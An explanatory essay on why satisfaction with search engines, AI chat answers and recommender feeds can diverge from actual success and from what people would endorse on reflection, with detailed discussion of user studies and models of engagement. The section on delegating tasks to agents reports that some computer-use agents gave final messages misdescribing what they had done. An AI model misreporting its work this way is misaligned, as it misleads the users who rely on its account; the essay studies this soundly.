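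Suppose one man makes two queries, rated 2 and 1. His outcome is 3, or 1.5 per query. Another man makes five queries, each rated 1, so his outcome is 5, or 1 per query. On this model the first man should be more satisfied, although the second found more useful information.

In the Bing sessions, satisfaction correlated at only 0.27 with outcome and −0.24 with effort, but at 0.77 with outcome divided by effort. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because outcome divided by the number of queries is the average query rating, and the same annotators rated both the queries and satisfaction with the session. The correlation may partly mean that people who have just rated the parts of a session give the whole session a rating close to the average. The annotators also hadn't needed the information themselves, so they may have underrated how irritating the search was.

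Low effort, like a low count of queries per session on Bing, can mean either that the searcher succeeded quickly or that they gave up. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) found that satisfaction rose fairly steadily with the number of results people stayed on for at least a minute, but satisfaction had no such simple relation to most measures of effort.

Jiang and colleagues also borrow from consumer research the idea that a buyer's satisfaction depends on what she expected and how far the product differed from it. If both men expected very useful results from every query, the first expected an outcome of 4 and got 75% of it, while the second expected 10 and got 50%. Ranking them by these percentages gives the same order as ranking them by outcome per query, and always will if everyone expects the same from each query.

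People's expectations differ, though. Wang and Liu, in *Investigating the role of in-situ user expectations in Web search*, describe them as an implicit reference point against which people judge a system. A lawyer who has set aside an afternoon to find a ruling may be delighted to find it in twenty minutes, while someone checking a shop's opening hours would be exasperated if it took two. A search engine could also improve for years without getting higher ratings if its users' expectations rose at the same rate.

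### Do better results satisfy people more?

Search engineers traditionally measure quality by having people judge whether each result is relevant to the query. *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), by Huffman and Hochster, found that a simple relevance score predicted people's satisfaction with a whole session surprisingly well. Adding information about the query improved the prediction.

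*The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough, 2007) found that the answer depends on how one adds up the relevance judgements. Twenty-six people each searched Google for pages about four topics, such as Mozart or a disease, with up to twelve minutes per topic. They rated the first ten pages from their best query as highly relevant (2), reasonably relevant (1) or not relevant (0), then said how satisfied they were with the results' accuracy, coverage and ranking.

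The sum of the ten ratings, called *cumulated gain*, correlated with searchers' satisfaction with accuracy (0.68), coverage (0.60) and ranking (0.79). The share of pages that were relevant correlated nearly as strongly. But the correlations were only 0.10, 0.10 and 0.26 for a more sophisticated measure, *normalised discounted cumulated gain*, which compares the order of the results with the best possible order of the same results. Ten equally mediocre pages therefore get the same perfect score as ten equally excellent ones, because reordering wouldn't improve either list. The searchers evidently cared more about how good the pages were than about their order.

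These findings suggest that people are happier with search results they consider relevant, but they provide little evidence about whether the searches succeeded. The participants judged both relevance and satisfaction themselves, and nobody checked whether they had learned anything true about Mozart. A convincing mistake on a page could have raised both ratings.

A step from 4 to 5 in the ratings also may not mean the same as a step from 3 to 4. In *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3*, Liu and Han compared 15,337 queries from four earlier studies in which people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In one study, which followed 50 people for a month, the share of relevant pages in the top ten was about 8 percentage points higher for queries rated 3 than for those rated 2. It was only 1 point higher for queries rated 4 than for those rated 3, and hardly differed between 4 and 5. In a laboratory study, the largest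 difference was between 1 and 2.

Liu and Han infer that people near the top of the scale are sensitive to small changes in quality. But the difference between a 4 and a 5 may instead reflect how much effort the search took. In a different laboratory study, people spent less time on the queries they rated higher, and the difference in time was about ten times as large between 5 and 4 as between 4 and 3. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that effort was especially useful for distinguishing sessions that left people very satisfied from those that left them merely satisfied. If effort does explain the difference, a search engine could raise its average rating from 4.2 to 4.4 by being quicker, without giving anyone a better answer.

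### Satisfied failures

*"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to count how often satisfaction and success don't match. In a talk about the paper, the engineer Yuya Matsumura (2018) reported that people failed but were satisfied in 28.3% of cases, and succeeded but were dissatisfied in 12.0%, for a total of 40.3%.

These figures show that searchers had failed in at least 32% of the cases where they were satisfied. The other 59.7% of cases were satisfied successes and dissatisfied failures. Even if all of them had been satisfied successes, searchers would have been satisfied in 88.0% of cases, and the 28.3% in which they were satisfied but failed would be 32% of those. The exact share would change with the tasks and with how strictly the researchers defined success and satisfaction, but only a very different definition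 would make satisfaction a safe sign of success.

Success is also hard to detect from behaviour. *Ordinary Search Engine Users Carrying Out Complex Search Tasks* (2012) compared 149 complex tasks that people answered correctly with 52 they got wrong, and found no significant difference in any of its measures of behaviour. With only 52 wrong answers, it could have missed modest differences. The people who performed best over the whole experiment did spend less time on pages of search results than those who performed worst, but this helps identify skilled searchers more than it helps tell whether a particular search succeeded.

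Companies have nonetheless had reasons to prefer satisfaction as a target. *Beyond Success Rate* (Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues, 2017) describes a metric that treats a Bing session as a timeline of actions and adds up their positive and negative effects on the user. The total, which the paper calls "utility" in a sense close to the economists', matched satisfaction ratings better than a metric that only predicted whether the search had succeeded. Bing adopted metrics of this kind as its main criterion for thousands of experiments a year.

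This makes sense if the aim is to please people, since a search that succeeds after ten minutes of frustration is worse than one that succeeds immediately. But reading time looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Return visits have the same limitation. Hu and colleagues found that they were moderately associated with satisfaction, but a person who doesn't know she was misled has no reason to stay away.

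### Faster, happier and sometimes wrong

AI systems that answer questions directly have made this gap easier to study, because they remove much of the effort of searching. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) reports an early experiment that randomly assigned people to one tool or the other. The ChatGPT group was more satisfied and rated its tool as more useful, but performed no better overall.

*How users interact with generative information retrieval systems*, by Liang and colleagues (2025), compared Bing Chat with ordinary Bing across 24 tasks. *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), reports that people in that study were more satisfied with the chat version, clicked less, finished sooner and felt more successful, although their actual success was no higher.

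In both studies people did about equally well with either tool, so the extra satisfaction could be justified by the work they saved. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder case, in which the AI was usually wrong. Ninety people were asked to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two cars in each of five tasks. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every task had a right answer. Some participants used a conventional search engine and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a language model that was already fairly old when the results appeared. The last task included a Toyota whose cargo space the model usually got wrong, because it gave the figure with the back seats up.

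| | Conventional search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The two groups rated their results almost equally reliable, which suggests that people with the AI tool hadn't noticed its mistake. Of the 51 people in that group, 30 made a single query on the last task, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. The 11 who made four or more queries all got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it.

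These people rated the experience once, after all five tasks, so their ratings don't show whether they were satisfied with the tasks they got wrong. On the averages above, the AI group made about 4.3 correct choices in 8 minutes, and the other group about 4.6 in 17. The AI group therefore made roughly twice as many correct choices per minute, so its higher rating fits the model of outcome relative to effort even when outcome means the number of choices that were actually correct. But the model measures effort in minutes, and a business that buys the wrong car loses much more than the nine minutes it saved.

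In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make the errors visible. They gave 120 people an AI search tool and, for two thirds of them, highlighted in red any figure to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. Some of these people also saw more probable figures in green. On the difficult task, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the improvement came from people querying the tool again. The researchers had set it up so that a second query would draw on correct figures, which real systems can't guarantee.

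Highlighting did not make people more satisfied. They rated the experience 4.2 without it, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colours, though these differences were not statistically significant. A product team choosing among the three designs by satisfaction would have no reason to pick the one that doubled the number of correct answers on the hard task.

### When chat does worse on both

People don't always prefer chat. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had 362 adults from New York and New Jersey pick a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. One group used a search box with filters for date and event type, another used only an AI chat, and a third had both. There was no right answer, so Allu and Kagan measured success by how much each person valued their chosen event. Participants said whether they would rather have a ticket or various amounts of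 cash up to $50, and one in 20 received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

| Average | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Time spent searching | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People who had only the chat took longest and were least satisfied with both the event and the search. They also valued their events less, though the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the group that had both tools. Chat was mostly a disadvantage for people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist or team did just as well with it.

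Allu and Kagan give two explanations. Without a menu, people asked for what they assumed was in the catalogue, so they searched too narrowly or for events that weren't there. Composing requests also seemed to use up their patience, and they tended to choose something near the top of the list. The results didn't differ detectably between the three language models used to write the replies. But all three received the same list of events from one retrieval system, so the experiment can't show how well a stronger model would do if it searched the catalogue itself.

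Allu and Kagan note that the valuations and the satisfaction ratings mostly agreed, and suggest that companies can judge such tools from surveys alone. That may be reasonable for a night out, because a person knows better than anyone else how much she wants to go to a concert, and both measures record her opinion of the same event. With the delivery cars, a person's opinion could differ from the right answer, and the tool that misled people would have scored better in a survey.

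### Leaving the task to an agent

A person who delegates a task may see even less of what happened. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a web browser for someone. The 74 tasks included finding information on live websites and taking actions, such as sending an email, on copies of real sites. A language model played 44 users, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge. It rewrote each task in that user's words, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. A separate check compared the outcome with the original task.

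These users were sometimes dissatisfied with completed tasks and satisfied with incomplete ones. When an agent fully completed a task, they gave it the top rating only 62.7% of the time and a rating of 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. When agents received the original instructions instead, those figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. One user in a hurry asked for a simple dinner based on a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent met three of the four requirements but replied with a list of options, and the user gave it 2 out of 5.

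Conversely, users judged 56% of failed actions to be done. Some of these weren't failures from the user's point of view. One user hiring a freelancer had asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent any offer, so the agent stopped. The user gave it a 5, but the automatic check recorded a failure. In other cases, the agent's final message misdescribed what it had done. When users had not asked the agent to stop, they believed a failed action was done 55% of the time if the message was misleading and 41% if it wasn't.

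After Li and colleagues showed users what had changed on the website, the share who thought a failed action had been completed fell from 56% to 27%. Asking users for a rating before and after showing them what happened is a good way to separate satisfaction with a result from satisfaction with a description of it.

But all of these users were simulated, and Li and colleagues warn that their ratings can't replace real people's. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which simulated users were wordier and more polite than 451 real ones and gave more complete information at the start. A real retired person might tolerate a long answer better than a language model playing her, or might not read it. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the two measures can disagree than of how often they do among real people.

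### Why people miss their own failures

The most basic reason a failed search can leave someone satisfied is that people search for things they don't know. Someone looking up the cargo space of a Toyota can't tell whether the figure she finds is right. She can judge whether the answer is clear, quick and on the subject, but those qualities don't depend much on whether it is true. Missing pages are even harder to notice than wrong answers, because nothing in the list of results shows that they are missing.

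A wrong answer can also end a search just as a right one does. A searcher who finds nothing knows she has to continue, but once she finds a plausible figure, the task feels finished. Checking the figure takes more effort and usually gives the same answer. Under the model in which satisfaction depends on outcome relative to effort, a careful searcher can therefore expect to be less satisfied than a careless one.

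Conversational answers may add to the problem by making people more confident. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) watched 22 people think aloud as they answered health questions using web search and an AI chat side by side. In a summary for the University of Regensburg, Kilian (2025) reports that chat felt easy but often increased people's confidence even when their results were incorrect. According to Yazan and colleagues, several participants considered chat more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". People can reasonably judge claims this way when they know the subject well, but false health advice can easily sound reasonable and seem to make sense.

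Yazan and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they are free to check. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and made half of the answers wrong. One wrong answer named the *Anopheles* mosquito as the deadliest single man-eating animal, when the correct answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

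Many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw the need. Checking everything can make a successful search tiresome, and people who check nothing can be satisfied with a wrong answer. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner, so the friendliness that made chatbots more engaging in Kirk and colleagues' trial may also make their mistakes harder to spot.

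Checking doesn't reliably correct a mistake, either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news stories as true.

Mood may affect how people feel after a search without improving their results. *The Role of Subjective Factors in the Information Search Process* found that people who were happier before and during a search felt better afterwards but had worse outcomes. They were also less satisfied, so feeling good after a search is not quite the same as being satisfied with it. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether being happy made people less careful.

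How long a mistake goes unnoticed depends on what the person does with the answer. A searcher who buys a washer of the wrong size will learn within days that the search failed, because the washer won't fit the tap, but the rating she gave the search won't change. If she was only curious about man-eating animals, she may repeat the wrong answer, the mosquito, for years.

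## How does approval on reflection differ from satisfaction?

Someone who is satisfied with a wrong answer would probably change her mind if she learned it was wrong. But satisfaction and approval can also differ when people know all the facts. A student who watches comedy the night before an exam may enjoy every minute while thinking he ought to be revising. A woman who spends an evening reading about her mother's illness may have a miserable time and be glad a month later that she did it.

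Unlike satisfaction, considered approval can depend on things outside the experience, such as the student's exam.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt set out his theory of second-order desires in a 1971 article on free will. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt thought that being a person required a particular kind of second-order desire, a *second-order volition*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that makes you act. An actor preparing to play a smoker has a second-order desire but no second-order volition to smoke if she wants to feel a craving for cigarettes but doesn't want it to make her smoke.

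The handout contrasts two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. The *unwilling addict* wants to act on her desire not to take it, while the *wanton addict* has no preference about which desire he acts on. If both take the drug, an observer sees the same behaviour. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought that neither has free will, because the unwilling addict's will is not the one she wants and the wanton has no view about what his will should be.

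A person can have mixed feelings about an activity without disapproving of it. Two people could both watch videos until midnight while half wanting to go to bed. If one of them has sided with her desire to go to bed, she is watching against her own second-order volition. The other may feel just as tired but not have taken a side, so it would be a mistake to say that he disapproves of his evening.

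People can also form a second-order volition quickly and on bad information, so it may not amount to considered approval or disapproval. Someone might want to be rid of her urge to read on her phone only because she falsely believes that doing so will ruin her eyesight. If she learned the truth, she might be happy to go on reading.

People can also disapprove of what they do without any lapse of self-control. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. She might rate most of her working days as pleasant and still think she is living the wrong life.

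### What a choice leaves out

In papers from 1973 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices alone do not show what people prefer. Brown illustrates the argument with a smoker lighting a cigarette. An onlooker can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward he thinks he deserves or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen wrote that to find out, we need "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion".

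Brown applies this to someone who scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He lists six possible explanations:

- She enjoys videos like the second one and wants more of them.
- It caught her eye, but she has no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught her eye, but she thinks such videos are a waste of time and would prefer the first kind.
- It caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds are a waste of time and would prefer a third.
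- She had stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking to her.
- She hated it, kept watching anyway and wants no more like it.

A recommender that responds by showing her more of the second kind is right only in the first case. In the second and fifth cases, the twelve seconds are no evidence of what to show her next, and in the other three she wants something else. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video is barely a decision. Even someone who believes that choices reveal preferences might therefore doubt that she made a choice.

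Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely mainly on signals like this. That is a stronger claim than Sen's. If people lingered equally on things they endorsed and things they didn't, a recommender trained on their viewing would neither favor nor disfavor what they endorsed. To support Brown's claim, researchers need evidence that people are especially likely to react to things they disapprove of.

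### Regret, values and endorsement

Researchers rarely measure approval on reflection directly. They more often ask people whether they regret something or what they value in general, and either answer can differ from what a person would endorse after informed reflection.

Regret is a feeling that depends partly on luck. Suppose a man watches football instead of practising for his driving test. He will probably regret watching it if he fails and probably won't if he passes, even though he made the same decision. People also can't regret a loss they never notice, such as a friend's message they missed while scrolling.

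Stated values are too general to settle whether a person approves of how they spent a particular evening. A nurse may say that she values helping others above almost everything and still approve of an hour spent on celebrity gossip. The two are consistent because she never said that every hour should go to her highest value.

A researcher could find out whether the viewer with the dripping tap approves of her extra 46 minutes by waiting until she is rested, showing her what she watched and for how long, and asking whether she would want the next such evening to go the same way. She might say that the first 15 minutes helped her unwind and the rest were a waste. If the researcher had only asked at breakfast whether she regretted the evening, she would have said yes, and the data would not have shown that the first 15 minutes helped her.

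### Limits people set for themselves

Some choices are better evidence of second-order desires than others. A person who blocks an app for tomorrow is acting on a preference about whether she should follow tomorrow's desire to use it. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used such choices to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems, which they define as using more than one would have chosen in advance.

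About 2,000 American adults joined the study through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Everyone installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override the limit immediately.

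Limits were optional, but 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to stop when they meant to.

Separately, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than other participants' use in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore led people to use them less later, as one would expect with a habit.

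The researchers combined the two results in an economic model. They assumed that the limits had completely removed people's self-control problems, which would mean that these problems directly added 22 minutes of use a day. But extra use today also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. With this effect included, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day in the model, or 31% of all use.

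The reduction of 22 minutes is an experimental result, while the 31% also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to costs. Allcott and colleagues' main assumption is that the limits removed the whole problem. They consider this conservative, because the total would be larger if the limits removed only part of it. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. The participants were also volunteers, though weighting the sample to look more like the American population increased the estimate.

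People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

A limit set in advance is closer to considered approval than a click is, but people set limits before they have all the facts. Participants who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their own future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use. Someone who limits herself to 20 minutes can't know that a friend will announce a baby's birth that evening. If she ignores the limit to read about the baby, she may well approve of that decision too.

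### When a feed conflicts with stated values

Allcott and colleagues measured how long people used social media, but people can also disapprove of what they see there. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's stated values with the posts that X's algorithm chose for them.

The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in each post. They estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account the participant followed would appear in the algorithmically ranked "For You" feed.

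For each person, the researchers compared how important the person said each value was with how much the algorithm amplified it. The average correlation was −0.150. People's values correlated at 0.302 with how often those values appeared in posts from the accounts they followed. So people followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify the values they considered less important.

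The conflict was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

| Average correlation with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the conflict. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they replied to a wider mix of posts, presumably to argue with some of them. Replies made up only 6.8% of these reactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted as much as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argued with a post would then see more posts like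 it, and might argue with those too.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, and 6.8% of 961 is about 65 replies. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the replies cause the conflict.

There may also be a simpler explanation. The algorithm gave its largest boosts to posts about obeying rules, security in society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated these boosts for users as a whole. If so, an algorithm that treated everyone alike could still produce a negative average correlation, as long as most people cared more about kindness than about rules. Republicans might show less conflict because they value tradition more.

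The algorithm has also changed since 2024, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged that angry replies had caused people to see more "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger). He said that X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

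A conflict with someone's stated values doesn't prove that she would disapprove of her feed. If she answers a post that mocks refugees, she may be acting on her values, and she may be glad the next day that she did. But she might not want the recommender to show her ten more such posts because she replied.

The participants also misjudged which values the algorithm amplified. When Epstein and colleagues asked them, their answers correlated with their own values at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats, so they thought their feeds suited them better than the feeds actually did. If asked whether they approved of their feeds, these users would have based their answers partly on this mistake.

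### Choosing a feed for someone else

People who describe their ideal feed may want to sound better informed or more open-minded than they are. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this problem by having young Americans design a feed for an invented person.

The research began with a survey about participants' own preferences. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively, as they would on social media. They then saw eight different posts from the same types of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but hadn't reacted to posts from those sources any more often.

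Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since one task rushed people and the other gave them time to think. The study also can't show how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who did not.

The remaining 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, took part in interviews. Each chose one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The participant described which values should guide that person's feed, then ranked or discarded each of 15 real Facebook posts. Finally, the interviewer showed the participant the same posts ranked by how many reactions they had received on Facebook.

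The participants' feeds resembled the most-engaging feed even less than random selections did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top and included a similar mix of political views. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment.

Four of the 20 people produced something close to the engagement ranking, for two reasons. Two of them reasoned as a social media company would, and one said the goal was to "get them to stay on the website as long as possible". The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so even on reflection they chose the same attention-grabbing posts they would have chosen on instinct.

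Designing a feed for someone else reduces the temptation to boast, but a participant might think that a young conservative ought to read opposing views without wanting to read views opposed to her own. Kim and colleagues accept that asking about invented people may have moved answers further from how participants would think about their own feeds. The results are therefore better evidence of what young adults think a good feed contains than of whether they approve of how they use their own.

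### Should reflection have the last word?

According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, most American users say they would like more accurate, nuanced, friendly and educational content. These answers can be sincere even when people's behaviour doesn't match them. Someone who asks for long articles about policy and never opens one may be trying to impress the researcher, or may sincerely wish that they wanted to read them. That wish is a second-order desire.

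The better reply is that some people give up money to act on these preferences. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study did this to get limits on their use, and then kept the limits. Earlier research found that people sometimes accept such restrictions to please the experimenter, or by mistake. That is less likely here, because participants lived with their limits for 12 weeks, and those who wanted them most also tended to report more signs of addiction. On X, people's stated values also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they shared, but other people can see both, so they may be partly for show.

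What a person concludes on reflection can depend on who asks her and how. In Brown's example, the lawyer might become frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself being a lawyer. If he had asked how many clients she had helped that year, she might have gone home content. The guided process in the limits experiment may have influenced people's conclusions in a similar way, since it led them to compare their actual use with an ideal.

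But behaviour depends on framing too. The tap viewer watched 46 more minutes because the next video started by itself, and would probably have watched less if she had had to press a button each time. A researcher can at least ask about the same evening in several ways and on different days, and give more weight to answers that don't change. If the answers keep changing, the researcher should conclude that the person has no settled view.

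Reflection is also limited by what people know about themselves. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the services had shown her only what she asked for in advance, she might never have seen those recommendations. Brown suggests that a service could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the person wants more. The person's answer would then draw on what their behaviour had revealed.

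People may feel guilty about an evening that did them no harm. In the limits experiment, those who were paid to cut down reported slightly better overall well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Neither the payments nor the limits had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though people had reduced their use for six weeks at most when they answered.

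The financial cost also looks small. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average person $4.62 over three weeks. The extra use, at 48 minutes a day, comes to about 17 hours, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. In their model, people got nearly as much from the extra time as they gave up for it. The researchers stress that people can use something more than they would like and still gain a lot from it overall.

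This is a good reason not to treat guilt as a measure of harm, but disapproval doesn't have to be about harm. A man who hoped to learn the guitar this year may be happy and still disapprove of having spent his evenings on his phone. He objects because he wanted to use the time differently, and a happiness questionnaire wouldn't detect that.

Overriding what people do in favor of what they would endorse risks paternalism, because a service or government may end up imposing its own taste. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, acknowledges that users might still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflecting. If they did, a company might have good reasons to hide those posts, but it couldn't claim to be doing what its users would endorse. Matching a feed to people's values could also narrow it. Epstein told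 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger, though he suspects that many people, on reflection, would ask for a diverse feed.

The worry is weaker when people restrict themselves. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues favour tools such as prompts to set a limit, or default limits that users can change or switch off. These would be little trouble for the many people who are content with how much they use their phones. A ban is harder to justify this way. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s can't be justified by what teenagers would choose for themselves in advance because, as Allcott and colleagues point out, teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

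People may abandon even a self-imposed limit if it locks them out when they have a good reason to continue. Some participants in the experiment could therefore extend a limit after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. Temptation may fade during the wait, but a good reason to continue usually won't. Someone who wanted one more clip might put the phone down, while someone following news of a friend's operation could wait two minutes and read on.

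## What happens when a recommender is trained as if all these were one thing?

A recommender trained to increase time spent treats a person who stays for news of a friend's operation the same as one who stays because the next clip started automatically. It will show both more of whatever was on the screen. This can do harm because attention, satisfaction, usefulness and considered approval don't always rise together.

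Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a service whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. Any harm the service does in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour rather than from chasing advertising revenue.

### A longer session that is worth less

Suppose a viewer has a fixed chance, c, of continuing after each video. She watches the first video for certain, the second with probability c, the third with probability c², and so on. Adding these up gives an expected session of 1 ÷ (1 − c) videos.

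On feed A, c is 0.8, so she watches five videos on average. Each gives her 2 more units of utility (in the economists' sense) than whatever else she would have done with the time, for a total of +10. On feed B, c is 0.9 and she watches ten videos on average, but each gives her half a unit less than the alternative, for a total of −5. A service that tests both feeds and keeps the one with longer sessions will choose feed B.

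In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person can watch ten videos she would be better off without because two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate, share control of her behavior. The impulsive one reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate one decides whether she stays. The deliberate one also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account how long impulse is likely to keep her there.

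The model uses four numbers:

- *v* is how much an item is worth to the deliberate decision-maker while she still wants more.
- *W* is how much she would get from spending the time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*, after the way one potato chip leads to another.

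A session has two phases. In the first, the person still wants more and gains v − W from each item. This phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. In the second, she has had enough, but impulse carries her through another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each one. So:

Expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Expected utility (economists' sense) = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

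Feed A fits this model if v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The table shows what happens if the service makes the videos more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected videos | Utility to the viewer (economists' sense) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | +6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.95 | 24, if she opened the app | −9, so she doesn't open it |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions become almost three times as long and the viewer loses nine tenths of the benefit. When p is about 0.91, she watches 15 videos and gains nothing, and beyond that she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a service can change, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

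The service gets little warning of this from return visits. In the model, the viewer keeps opening the app as long as she expects to gain anything, then quits abruptly. Nobody in the model would use feed B, because the deliberate decision-maker would foresee the loss. Real people are worse at predicting their behavior. For example, participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment underestimated their future use. Someone who wrongly expects to stop once she has had enough may keep opening a feed that leaves her worse off.

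A service can't tell from session length alone which kind of feed it has. In the table, a p of 0.8 gives nine videos and a total of +6. A feed with no moreishness and a q of 8/9 also gives nine videos, but its total is +18 if each video is worth the same as before.

### Poor tutorials and better temptations

Longer sessions can be worse even for someone with perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a video on how to pair wireless earphones with a phone. One good video answers the question, so the person searches longer when the videos are poor.

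The viewer with the dripping tap might watch two videos on one feed, each worth 4 units more to her than the time it takes, and ten on another, each worth half a unit more than its time. She gains 8 units from the first feed and 5 from the second. Both are worth using, and impulse plays no part in either, but a service that maximises session length will choose the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold her interest for longer with items that are worth less.

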